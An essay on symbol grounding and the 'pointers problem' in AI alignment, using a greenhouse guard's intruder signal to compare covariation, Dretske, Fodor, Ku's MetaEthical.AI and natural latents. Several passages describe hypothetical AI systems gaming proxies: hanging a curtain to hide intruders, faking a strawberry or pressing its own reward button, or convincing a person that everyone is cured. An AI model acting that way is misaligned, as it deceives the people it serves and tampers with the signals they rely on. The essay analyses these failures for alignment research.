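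The other measure he suggested has a further fault. If a meteorite hits the greenhouse on one night in a million, there is almost no uncertainty about meteorites to begin with, so H(meteorite | "X") is at most 0.00002 bits, while H(intruder | "X") is 0.04 bits. If we chose the label with the least remaining uncertainty, we would conclude that the guard's neurons stand for meteorites.

If we could define conditions however we liked, almost anything could serve as a label. Armstrong imagines a chaotic system near the greenhouse, such as a waterfall. We could list every state the waterfall is in when "X" occurs and define C as its being in one of those states, so C would match "X" perfectly. With a complete deterministic model, the scientists could extend the list into the future, so the label would also pass tests on new nights.

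He adapted this from an older argument about computation, versions of which Putnam and Searle gave. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose the laws of physics lead each of a set of possible starting states of a waterfall to a different final state. We can number the starting states from 1 upwards, choose any rule that rearranges these numbers, and give each final state the number that the rule assigns to its starting state. Under this numbering, the waterfall carries out the rule, which might represent a program for playing chess. Some philosophers conclude that a computation has a meaning only relative to an observer.

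Aaronson replies that to play chess with the waterfall, someone would have to convert a position on the board into a state of the water, then convert the resulting state back into a good move. Any procedure that could do this would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself, and would play just as well without the waterfall. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they ask which problems in a class are the hardest. They convert one problem into another, and the comparison is informative only if the method of conversion is too weak to solve the problems by itself. The result by Sutter and colleagues, in which complex enough maps matched any network to any algorithm, seems to call for the same restriction on the maps.

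Armstrong therefore proposes that we penalise complicated definitions, and that each candidate should make sense without reference to "X". He allows some exceptions. For instance, to find out whether somebody counts black swans as swans, we may have to compare *swan* with *white swan*, and we would consider *white swan* only because of how her symbol behaves.

A theorem of Leslie Valiant's, which Aaronson uses to discuss Occam's razor, helps to show why short definitions deserve more trust. Suppose we consider only labels that take k bits to describe, and one of them matches "X" on m nights chosen at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the label will also match "X" on at least a proportion 1 − ε of nights drawn in the same way, provided that

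m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, a label of 20 bits needs about 1,850 nights. A list of waterfall states compiled from past observations takes at least one bit for each night it covers, so k is at least m. Such a list would need at least 69 times as many nights as it covers, so the scientists would never have enough, however long they observed.

But the penalty needed to exclude mannequins can depend on how common they are. Suppose that "or mannequin" adds 10 bits to a definition, and that the scientists subtract 0.01 from a label's score for each bit. The longer label fits better by 0.08 but loses 0.10 to the penalty, so "X" means *intruder*. If a shop started storing its mannequins in the greenhouse and they appeared on 5% of nights, the longer label would fit better by 0.28, and "X" would mean *intruder or mannequin*. The guard would have started to think about mannequins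 because a shop moved them, although her brain would respond to everything as before.

Armstrong's last restriction is that correlation can be used to test a pairing between an internal variable and a condition, but not to find one. If we hold "X" fixed and search for the best condition, we end up with the mannequins. If we hold the condition fixed and search for the best internal variable, we can end up with something the guard doesn't think. A superintelligence with access to everything she senses could calculate whether there was an intruder far better than she can, and the result would be a function of her brain state that correlates with intruders better than "X" does.

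He suggests choosing the internal variable in some other way, for example by asking a person whether she feels hot and seeing which parts of her brain are active when she hears the question and when she answers yes. This is a sensible method, but like the labelling of the Sydney Opera House neuron, it relies on words whose meanings are already known. The labelling also depends heavily on which candidates are chosen before any measurement.

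### Letting another agent supply the label

A later version of the proposal leaves the choice of candidates to an interpreter. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, compares the problem to an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered script. The encyclopaedia contains a great deal of information about the world, but we can't use it without a short bilingual text. If it were random marks, a translation that turned it into a true account of the world would have to be enormous, because all of the information would be in the translation, as it was in the waterfall labels.

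An interpreter can estimate what the guard believes about intruders and also form her own view of whether one is there. In Armstrong's terms, the guard's symbol is *perfectly grounded* if these two estimates agree whatever the interpreter has observed. Nobody meets this standard. For example, if the symbol is about how many people are in a room, the interpreter should trust the guard's estimate when only the guard is in the room, and her own when only she is. Armstrong therefore asks what a symbol is grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether it is well grounded.

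This allows for error, since the interpreter can take the symbol to mean *intruder* and distrust it when she knows there are mannequins about. But it relies on her already having a concept of an intruder, and the theory doesn't explain how she got it. She might also use a label that corresponds to nothing in the other person's mind. In Armstrong's example, someone feels fear and disgust together only when he is cold, and an observer who treats the combination as a single symbol for cold can predict the temperature from it. Such a label would be harmless in a weather forecast but could matter a great deal in a utility function, because reducing someone's fear and warming his room are different actions.

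Armstrong has since worked on how to extend a concept sensibly to new situations, a question that no set of past environments could settle. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. The guard may one day have to decide whether a delivery robot that enters the greenhouse is an intruder. Her symbol might occur in response to the robot, but that would show only how she reacted, and she might change her mind after thinking about it.

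### The lock and the curtain

The choice of label matters most when someone acts on it. Suppose that each night on which the labelled condition holds costs 1,000. An AI system can do nothing, fit a lock that costs 10 a night and keeps every intruder out, or hang a curtain that costs 1 a night and hides both intruders and mannequins from the guard. The expected cost of an action is its price plus

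1,000 × P(condition | do(action)),

where "do" means that we use the probability that results from taking the action. A causal model supplies this probability, and gives the following costs:

| Label for "X" | Do nothing | Fit the lock | Hang the curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| intruder | 50 | 10 | 51 |
| intruder or mannequin | 60 | 20 | 61 |
| human-shaped image in the guard's eyes | 60 | 20 | 1 |

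The system fits the lock under either of the first two labels, but under the third it hangs the curtain, which does not stop burglars. If intruders are what the guard cares about, the curtain leaves her with a cost of 51 a night instead of a possible 10. The disjunctive label might lead the system to waste money removing mannequins, but never more than their expected cost of 10 a night.

In this case, choosing the wrong link in the causal chain does more harm than choosing a disjunction, partly because the guard wants to avoid what "X" stands for. Suppose she also has a symbol for visits from a friend, worth 100 each, and a life-sized model of him costs 5. If the label were *friend or model of him*, the system could gain 95 by putting the model at the door. For things that a person wants, a disjunctive label can be as harmful as one that refers to an image, because the system can supply whichever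 alternative is cheapest.

The second and third labels have the same costs in the first two columns, and before anyone hangs a curtain they also covary equally well with "X". Armstrong's remedy for the black cats was to look at a wider set of environments. Here is what happens to the mutual information if we include nights with the curtain:

| Candidate label | Bits shared with "X", no curtain | Bits shared with "X", curtain on half of all nights |
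|---|---|---|
| intruder | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| intruder or mannequin | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| human-shaped image | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The wider set breaks the tie in favour of the image. A penalty for complexity doesn't obviously help, since *human-shaped image* is a fairly simple condition that we can define in terms of light and retinas without mentioning "X".

One might reply that the guard cares about images only because they are signs of intruders. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an ordinary utility function cannot express this. It can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx therefore places values in a causal network and defines the value of an outcome o as

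V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is the difference that bringing o about would make, in the person's own model of the world, to the expected value of that other outcome.

Suppose the guard's estimates match the figures above and images have no value for their own sake. The probability of an intruder is 0.83 when there is an image and 0 when there isn't. If we used these probabilities directly, an image would have a value of −833. But creating or removing an image leaves the probability of an intruder at 0.05, so the image's impact is 0 and the curtain is worth nothing to her.

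This gives the right answer and explains why the curtain doesn't help. But it requires a network in which one variable is already labelled *image* and another *intruder*. De Font-Reaulx aims to predict what people value, and takes the contents of their values for granted. Scientists who began with unlabelled variables would learn something from the network's shape, for example that v inherits its weight from another variable, but they would then have to label that other variable.

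### Dretske's and Fodor's rules in the greenhouse

By Dretske's 1981 definition, "X" does not carry the information that there is an intruder, because the probability of an intruder given "X" is only 0.83. His 1988 theory can avoid this problem if the guard learned her job somewhere without mannequins, just as the girl who whistled for dogs grew up without foxes. The guard might have learned to shout whenever "X" occurred there because people ran away when she did.

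A model of the greenhouse as it is tonight doesn't include her training. The scientists could extend the model into the past, but they would still need to decide which past events counted as learning. They would also need a reason to interpret "X" as intruders rather than human-shaped images, which it indicated just as well during her training. Shea's account gives them a reason. She kept shouting because people ran away, and a human-shaped image that wasn't cast by a person would not have run away.

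Fodor's condition excludes mannequins in the same way as foxes, because the guard could learn to recognise them and still respond to intruders.

The curtain is a harder case for Fodor because it stops intruders from causing "X" without changing what a human-shaped image would do if one reached the guard's eyes. If she detects people only by sight, "X" then means the image, just as a symbol that dogs cause through a single visual pattern means the pattern. Fodor can't reply, as he could about dogs, that the change is too large to count, because hanging a curtain is a smaller change than making her forget what people look like.

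He could say that the curtain leaves the law intact, because the law is that intruders cause "X" other things being equal, and other things are not equal when a curtain is in the way. This seems right, since we don't think a closed door changes what anybody's thoughts are about. But the scientists would need to know which changes break a law and which only prevent it from operating. In a causal model, both appear as changes that stop one variable from affecting another.

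| Rule | Label for "X" | What the scientists must add to the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| strongest covariation | human-shaped image | a list of candidates and a set of environments |
| covariation with a penalty for complexity | depends on the penalty | a language for definitions and a price per bit |
| Dretske's functions | intruder, if she trained without mannequins and images don't count | a history, and a way to choose among the things that "X" indicated |
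| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | intruder, if the curtain breaks no law | a measure of the size of changes, and a list of laws |

### Pointing at the causes of the data

AI researchers face a similar problem when they train a system on examples that people have labelled. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, from Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed AI alignment, describes a hypothetical system being trained to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The designers want the system to learn the concept of a strawberry, but *whatever makes this person think there is a strawberry* fits the examples at least as well, and *whatever gets the button pressed* fits them best.

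If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, a fact about the button can explain that example, but no fact about strawberries can. A concept can account for everything earlier in the causal chain but nothing later. A system that chose the concept with the best fit might make a convincing plastic strawberry, or a small robot that ran over and pressed the button. It might also choose the right concept at first and switch only once it understood people well enough to model the person at the button.

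The button corresponds to "X", and the strawberry to the intruder. But the designers know what they mean by a strawberry and can choose the examples accordingly, while scientists who study the guard have to find out what her symbol means. Even with this advantage, the designers can't rely on fit.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* turns the problem into a small formal model, in which the goal is to put an apricot on a plate. The apricot is a *latent variable*, meaning that the system has to infer it from what it observes. During training, the system has a limited range of actions and receives a reward exactly when there is an apricot. Later it gains new actions, some of which produce the reward more easily without any apricot. The challenge is to find a training method that would lead the system to use its new abilities to provide apricots. Hanging the curtain is a new action of this kind,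 since the record of ordinary nights doesn't distinguish a system that would hang it from one that wouldn't.

Experiments to decide between the two concepts favour the wrong one here. If the system presses the button itself when there is no strawberry, the example counts as positive, which supports the button. If scientists hang a curtain and send someone into the greenhouse, "X" will not occur, which supports the image. Arbital suggests that the system should instead describe the alternatives and ask people which one they meant. It also considers making the system imitate past successes closely, down to buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket, which would be safe but of limited use to anyone who wanted something new.

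Another suggestion is to forbid concepts that refer to the person or the button. But a description of the object can implicitly include information about the person. A detailed enough description of the form *an object whose surface reflects light in such-and-such a way* might pick out exactly the things that would fool her. Limits on complexity may help here, as they do with the waterfall. The article considers fixing the limit once the system has learned the concept fairly well, so that it could not later add a hidden model of the person.

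Other proposals do not depend on fit. June Ku, in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, accepts that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and explains reference to outside things by how a more complex system reasons. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for the reason behind a correlation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a *glider* is a pattern that moves one square diagonally every four steps. If two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, a glider that passes the first can reach the second 100 steps later. The glider then causes the correlation between their readings, although neither sensor detects gliders as such.

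An intruder in the greenhouse would tend to cause an image in the guard's eyes, a reading on the heat camera and footprints in the soil, all together. The image does not explain the footprints, and a mannequin explains neither the footprints nor the heat. This is a better reason to choose *intruder* than any score for fit. But it shows only that intruders are the common cause of these signs, so the scientists would still have to show that "X" stands for that cause and not for one of the signs.

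A simpler approach is to train the system not to interfere with the signal, for instance by penalising it whenever it hangs a curtain. In *Environmental goals*, Yudkowsky grants that this is much easier to try with existing methods, but doubts that it would direct the system towards the right thing. If someone else tampered with the reward button, he would expect a system that had identified apricots as its goal to keep providing them, but would be less hopeful about one that had learned only to leave the button alone. Likewise, a system that had learned only not to hang curtains would have no reason to take down one that a burglar had hung.

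## Building reference from sensory states and causal descriptions

The guard in the greenhouse would refuse the curtain, because she would work out that burglars could still come in behind it. Covariation rules don't use this reasoning when they label "X". June Ku's *MetaEthical.AI*, a project that derives a goal for an AI from the brains of adult humans, bases reference on such reasoning. Ku wrote it as a computer program so that every philosophical step would have to be exact.

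### From a brain to a utility function

Ku (2019), in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, outlines a program that starts with a causal model of the world and the brains in it. Ku assumes that this model already divides the world into suitable variables, perhaps because an oracle supplied the model or the AI inferred it.

The program then looks for the *decision algorithm* that each brain carries out, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of bare physical states. An *implementation function*, f, translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm. It must give the same result whether we let the brain run for a moment and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm. If b is a brain state, then roughly

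f(the brain state that follows b) = the algorithm state that follows f(b).

Many algorithms could pass this test if f can be arbitrarily complicated, as Sutter and colleagues found with artificial networks. Ku therefore prefers an algorithm that compresses the brain's workings into a short account of how one brain state leads to the next. A translation that listed every brain state separately would not be compressed. Ku also applies a principle of charity: the algorithm's beliefs should obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models that the brain represents, and its choices should serve its preferences. The algorithm should also explain as much of the brain as possible.

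So far the algorithm contains symbols without meanings. Ku first assigns meanings to sensory states, each of which refers to its own occurrence. Every other term refers through a logical or causal description built from these, such as *the cause of these sensory states*.

The program simulates many ways in which a person's thinking might continue, rather than simply adopting her current preferences. It gives more weight to those that satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value, and less to those in which noise or bias has changed her. The resulting utility function still uses her own symbols, so the program replaces each symbol with what it refers to in the world before combining different people's utility functions into one. The labels given to outcomes also affect this compromise. A reader of the outline pointed out that treating two outcomes as the same changes the distances between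 people's preference orderings.

### Earning reference to the outside world

Ku rejects the causal theory of reference. In reply to a commenter on a 2021 talk about the project, Ku wrote that reference to anything beyond a system's own sensory states "is earned by reasoning". On Ku's view, a brain refers to such things if the content *the cause of this and that sensory state* explains the brain's workings and behaviour better than *this sensory state* does.

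The door alarm presumably fails this test, since nothing it does depends on why its circuit broke. The guard seems to pass. Suppose she sees a human shape, looks for footprints and refuses to apply "X" to the curtain. If "X" means *human-shaped image*, her search is puzzling and her refusal is a mistake. If it means *whatever causes both the shape and the footprints*, both actions make sense. The scientists therefore have a reason to reject *human-shaped image* as the label for "X", even though the image covaries more closely with it.

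Ku calls this approach *neo-descriptivist*. Descriptivists hold that a term refers to whatever fits a description the thinker associates with it. Ku distinguishes a term's reference from its *intension*, which is roughly a function from possible worlds to what the term refers to in each. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals in our world. But in a world where some animals had hearts and no kidneys, only the first term would refer to those animals. The two terms therefore have different intensions, which is how they can differ in meaning.

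A term's intension does not depend on which of these worlds is the actual one. In Ku's view, this makes intensions suitable for explaining behaviour by processes inside the brain, since whether a distant object is the referent could not directly influence those processes. It also means that identical brains have identical intensions. Swampman would therefore have Davidson's concepts from his first moment, although any description that mentioned his past would fit nothing. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could share the concept *the liquid that causes these sensory states*, which would refer to H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. Empty concepts need no separate treatment, because the function can return nothing for the actual world.

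### The heater and the cooler

The commenter doubted that a brain's inner organisation could settle what its desires are about. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring closes a switch when the room gets cold. If the switch runs a heater, the device keeps the room warm, but if it runs a cooler, the device makes a cold room colder. We can't say even roughly what the thermostat's goal is, or whether two such thermostats have compatible goals, until we know what they are connected to.

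The commenter thought the same was true of people. If a new superintelligence first met someone whose brain was wired to produce constant pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in the environment where they evolved, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains in both cases would be basically the same.

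On Ku's view, the thermostat is too simple to refer to anything outside itself, so it has no goal concerning the room, whatever device its switch controls. That seems acceptable for a thermostat, and people are different in a relevant way. If someone secretly connected a woman's heating switch to a cooler, she would press it, feel the cold and look for another way to get warm. Her reasoning shows that she wanted warmth, whereas nothing inside the thermostat distinguishes being wired to a heater from being wired to a cooler.

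But the wiring matters again when the program replaces terms with their referents. To find what *the cause of this pleasure* refers to, the program has to check what causes the pleasure, which is the wire for the person who has one. If her concept of what she values contained only this description, an AI acting for her would protect the wire. It probably also contains other things, such as what she remembers enjoying before the operation. Ku accepts that reference depends on the world and denies only that outside causes give a term its intension, so the commenter's point still holds for the labels, which are what an AI would act on.

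### Who the explanation is for

The commenter then denied holding a causal theory and asked for whom Ku's explanation was supposed to be better. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with perfect knowledge of the physical world, could predict which button a person will press more accurately than any psychologist. It would not need to attribute beliefs or desires to people, so it would have no reason to prefer one account of their contents to another. The commenter would want to tell the demon to interpret people by their own standards.

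Ku had already said that physical states count as real beliefs and desires if they play the right role. The program also gives part of an answer by defining what makes one explanation better than another in terms of compression and charity. Even the demon could calculate which of two algorithms gives the shorter account of a brain. But the length of an account depends on the language it is written in, and somebody has to decide how much compression to give up for a gain in rationality.

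Those choices can change the labels. A man who leaves his bank statements unopened is acting sensibly if he wants to avoid seeing bad figures, but much less so if he wants to avoid debt. The more weight the program gives to rational action, the stronger the case for saying he wants to avoid the figures, even if he would say the debt worries him. Ku's simulations might correct this, since on reflection he might want to face the debt, but the program would have to interpret his reflections too. The commenter's question now seems to be about who sets the weights.

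### Ignorance, error and the choice of cause

Descriptivism also faces two standard objections, which Kripke made famous. The first is that people can think about someone they can't uniquely describe. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, yet they can think about him. The second is that people can think about someone even when their description fits someone else. If a stranger had secretly proved the theorem for which Kurt Gödel is famous, people whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved it would still be thinking about him, not the stranger.

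Ku's approach can answer both objections with a causal description. A person might think of Feynman as *the man from whom this name reached me*, which picks him out whatever else she knows about him. Few people have formulated such a description, so Ku would have to find it in their dispositions to reason. The answer also builds a causal theory into the description, which then has to specify the relevant cause.

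*The cause of this image* could refer to the light, the intruder or the gang leader who sent him. Ku's phrase "this and that sensory state" excludes some of the nearer causes. If the guard sees a shape and hears footsteps, she cannot mean the light, because it did not cause the sound. But the gang leader caused both, so the description would have to specify the *nearest* common cause. Even that might not be enough if she could only see, because the nearest common cause of everything she saw might be a lit, human-shaped surface, which a mannequin also has.

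*Half-baked idea* (2025) suggests choosing the cause by what people can easily control. Its example is a video game in which everything is made of small balls, light is made of particles, and the player wants to push boxes to a certain place. Whenever the player moves, the game swaps some balls at random. The player can easily move a box but not a particular ball or particle of light, so an AI should conclude that the player cares about boxes.

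The proposal gives a reason to ignore single molecules and rays of light. It includes the caveat that the reasoning is less successful with images, because people can easily control what they see, for instance by closing their eyes. It also relies on a preference for models that predict well and contain many objects of the right sort. A commenter objected that an AI might still assign the chosen properties to atoms or to a person's individual cells.

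### When the person's model of the world is wrong

A description can be clear and still fit nothing in the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this could happen to much of what people value. He treats a person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function over the variables in that model. Most of these are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person infers from what she sees and hears.

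She cares about the true values of these variables, not her estimates of them. She may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though she will never find out. Suppose an AI tried to learn her values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She would rank a world lower if she noticed mass graves in the news, but would miss a genocide that the pictures did not show. The AI might then conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she could not foresee all their effects, and some might not fit her model at all, as genetic engineering might not fit a premodern person's.

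Wentworth also imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that used her model of the world would predict poorly, but a better model might not contain the variables her utility function refers to. The *pointers problem* is to find which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and to say what "correspond" means.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gives a less exotic example in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes them. Assuming a hidden condition can still be convenient because it can make a model simpler. With five symptoms, a model might need ten links to connect every pair, but only five to connect each symptom to a common cause.

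Suppose a woman wants an AI to reduce depression, and consider only two symptoms, sleeplessness and low mood. Out of 100 people, 40 have both, 10 have only the first, 10 have only the second, and 40 have neither. She judges 50 of them to be depressed: everyone with both symptoms and half of those with one. The labels *both symptoms* and *at least one symptom* then share exactly the same information with her judgement, 0.61 bits. But they recommend different treatments if a sleeping pill ends everyone's sleeplessness without affecting mood, while a therapy completely cures 30 of the people who have both symptoms:

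| Treatment | People left with both symptoms | People left with at least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 60 |
| sleeping pill | 0 | 50 |
| therapy | 10 | 30 |

Covariation gives no basis for choosing between the pill and the therapy. The label that fits best is *people she takes to be depressed*, and an AI that used it could succeed just by convincing her that everyone was well. Her own description, *the one condition that causes sleeplessness and low mood*, doesn't help either. If the symptoms only cause each other, nothing fits that description, and the AI has no reason to treat anybody. The AI could look for the closest fit, but it would need a measure of closeness, and both labels are plausible candidates.

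### Deferring to a better model

Wentworth treats the problem as one of translating between two models. Demski doubts that this is quite right, partly because there may be no good translation. He suggests taking the point of view of the person who wants help. She can believe that an AI tracks depression better than she does, just as she might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of it. The AI should therefore use models that she believes track what she cares about. In her model, the AI's estimates should correlate with the true level of depression, not with her estimates of it, because the AI could make her estimates match its own by fooling her.

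This respects the fact that she wants depression itself to be reduced. But the AI would have to know what she believes about its reliability, and her belief that it tracks depression already contains the symbol that needs a label. She might also trust it for bad reasons.

Demski also develops the ghost example, imagining people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values without the explanation, give up everything they had justified that way, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. An AI could perhaps predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

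A review of Wentworth's post proposes a formal solution in which a person has a fixed, very loose model of the basic things she cares about and considers many detailed hypotheses that refine it, without ever committing to one. Each hypothesis includes a function ι that maps its detailed states to the basic ones. If r assigns values to basic states, the value of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)), so her utility function applies whichever hypothesis is true. The AI would use her range of hypotheses as well as her values, and could do better than she does because it can observe more and has a computer.

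This works if her basic categories are loose enough to fit the actual world. If they include ghosts or a single cause of depression, every hypothesis must include something that counts as a ghost or as that cause. Scientists studying her brain would also have to discover r and the basic categories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise assumes a function that gives the strength of each feature a person cares about in any course of events. The value of the events is then the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. This specifies precisely what the scientists would need, but not how to find it.

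### Latent variables that any good model contains

Translation would be easier if different agents had to use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this holds in some cases. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

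- *mediation*: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂;
- *redundancy*: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Either of two separate portions of the gas is enough to determine it, and the portions have almost nothing else in common.

If one agent's latent variable Λ is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's latent variable, provided that his also satisfies mediation. His variable must then carry everything that X₁ and X₂ share, including Λ. Only natural latent variables have this guarantee, because the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Λ must be recoverable from either.

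The theorem also has an approximate version. If mediation is exact and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, the other agent's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. Let X₁ be a human-shaped image in the greenhouse, X₂ footprints, and Λ the presence of an intruder, and suppose that intruders always leave footprints and nothing else does. Because of the mannequins, the image leaves 0.04 bits of uncertainty about intruders. An AI's variable could then leave up to 0.08 bits, and a variable that recorded only the image would leave just 0.04. So as long as mannequins are rare, an AI could satisfy the approximate theorem and still confuse the image with the intruder, and an AI with that confusion might hang the curtain.

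The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, whereas the pointers problem is most serious when a person's model predicts badly. If the woman thinks one hidden condition causes both sleeplessness and low mood, she may be wrong about what the sleeping pill will do, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to her concept of depression. A related theory, Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* (2025), has a similar limitation. According to *Elementary condensation*, it implies that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it, but people may divide it up badly.

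In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold for predicting which concepts different minds will share. He says that they reveal little about how minds represent these concepts, and that he is now mainly looking for the next foothold. A commenter suspects that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI might not form them.

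*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely considers friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what a person's utility function would contain. It proposes testing the mathematics on a wider list that includes monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubts that even *chair* is a natural concept, because chairs vary so much physically and are united by the fact that a person can sit on them.
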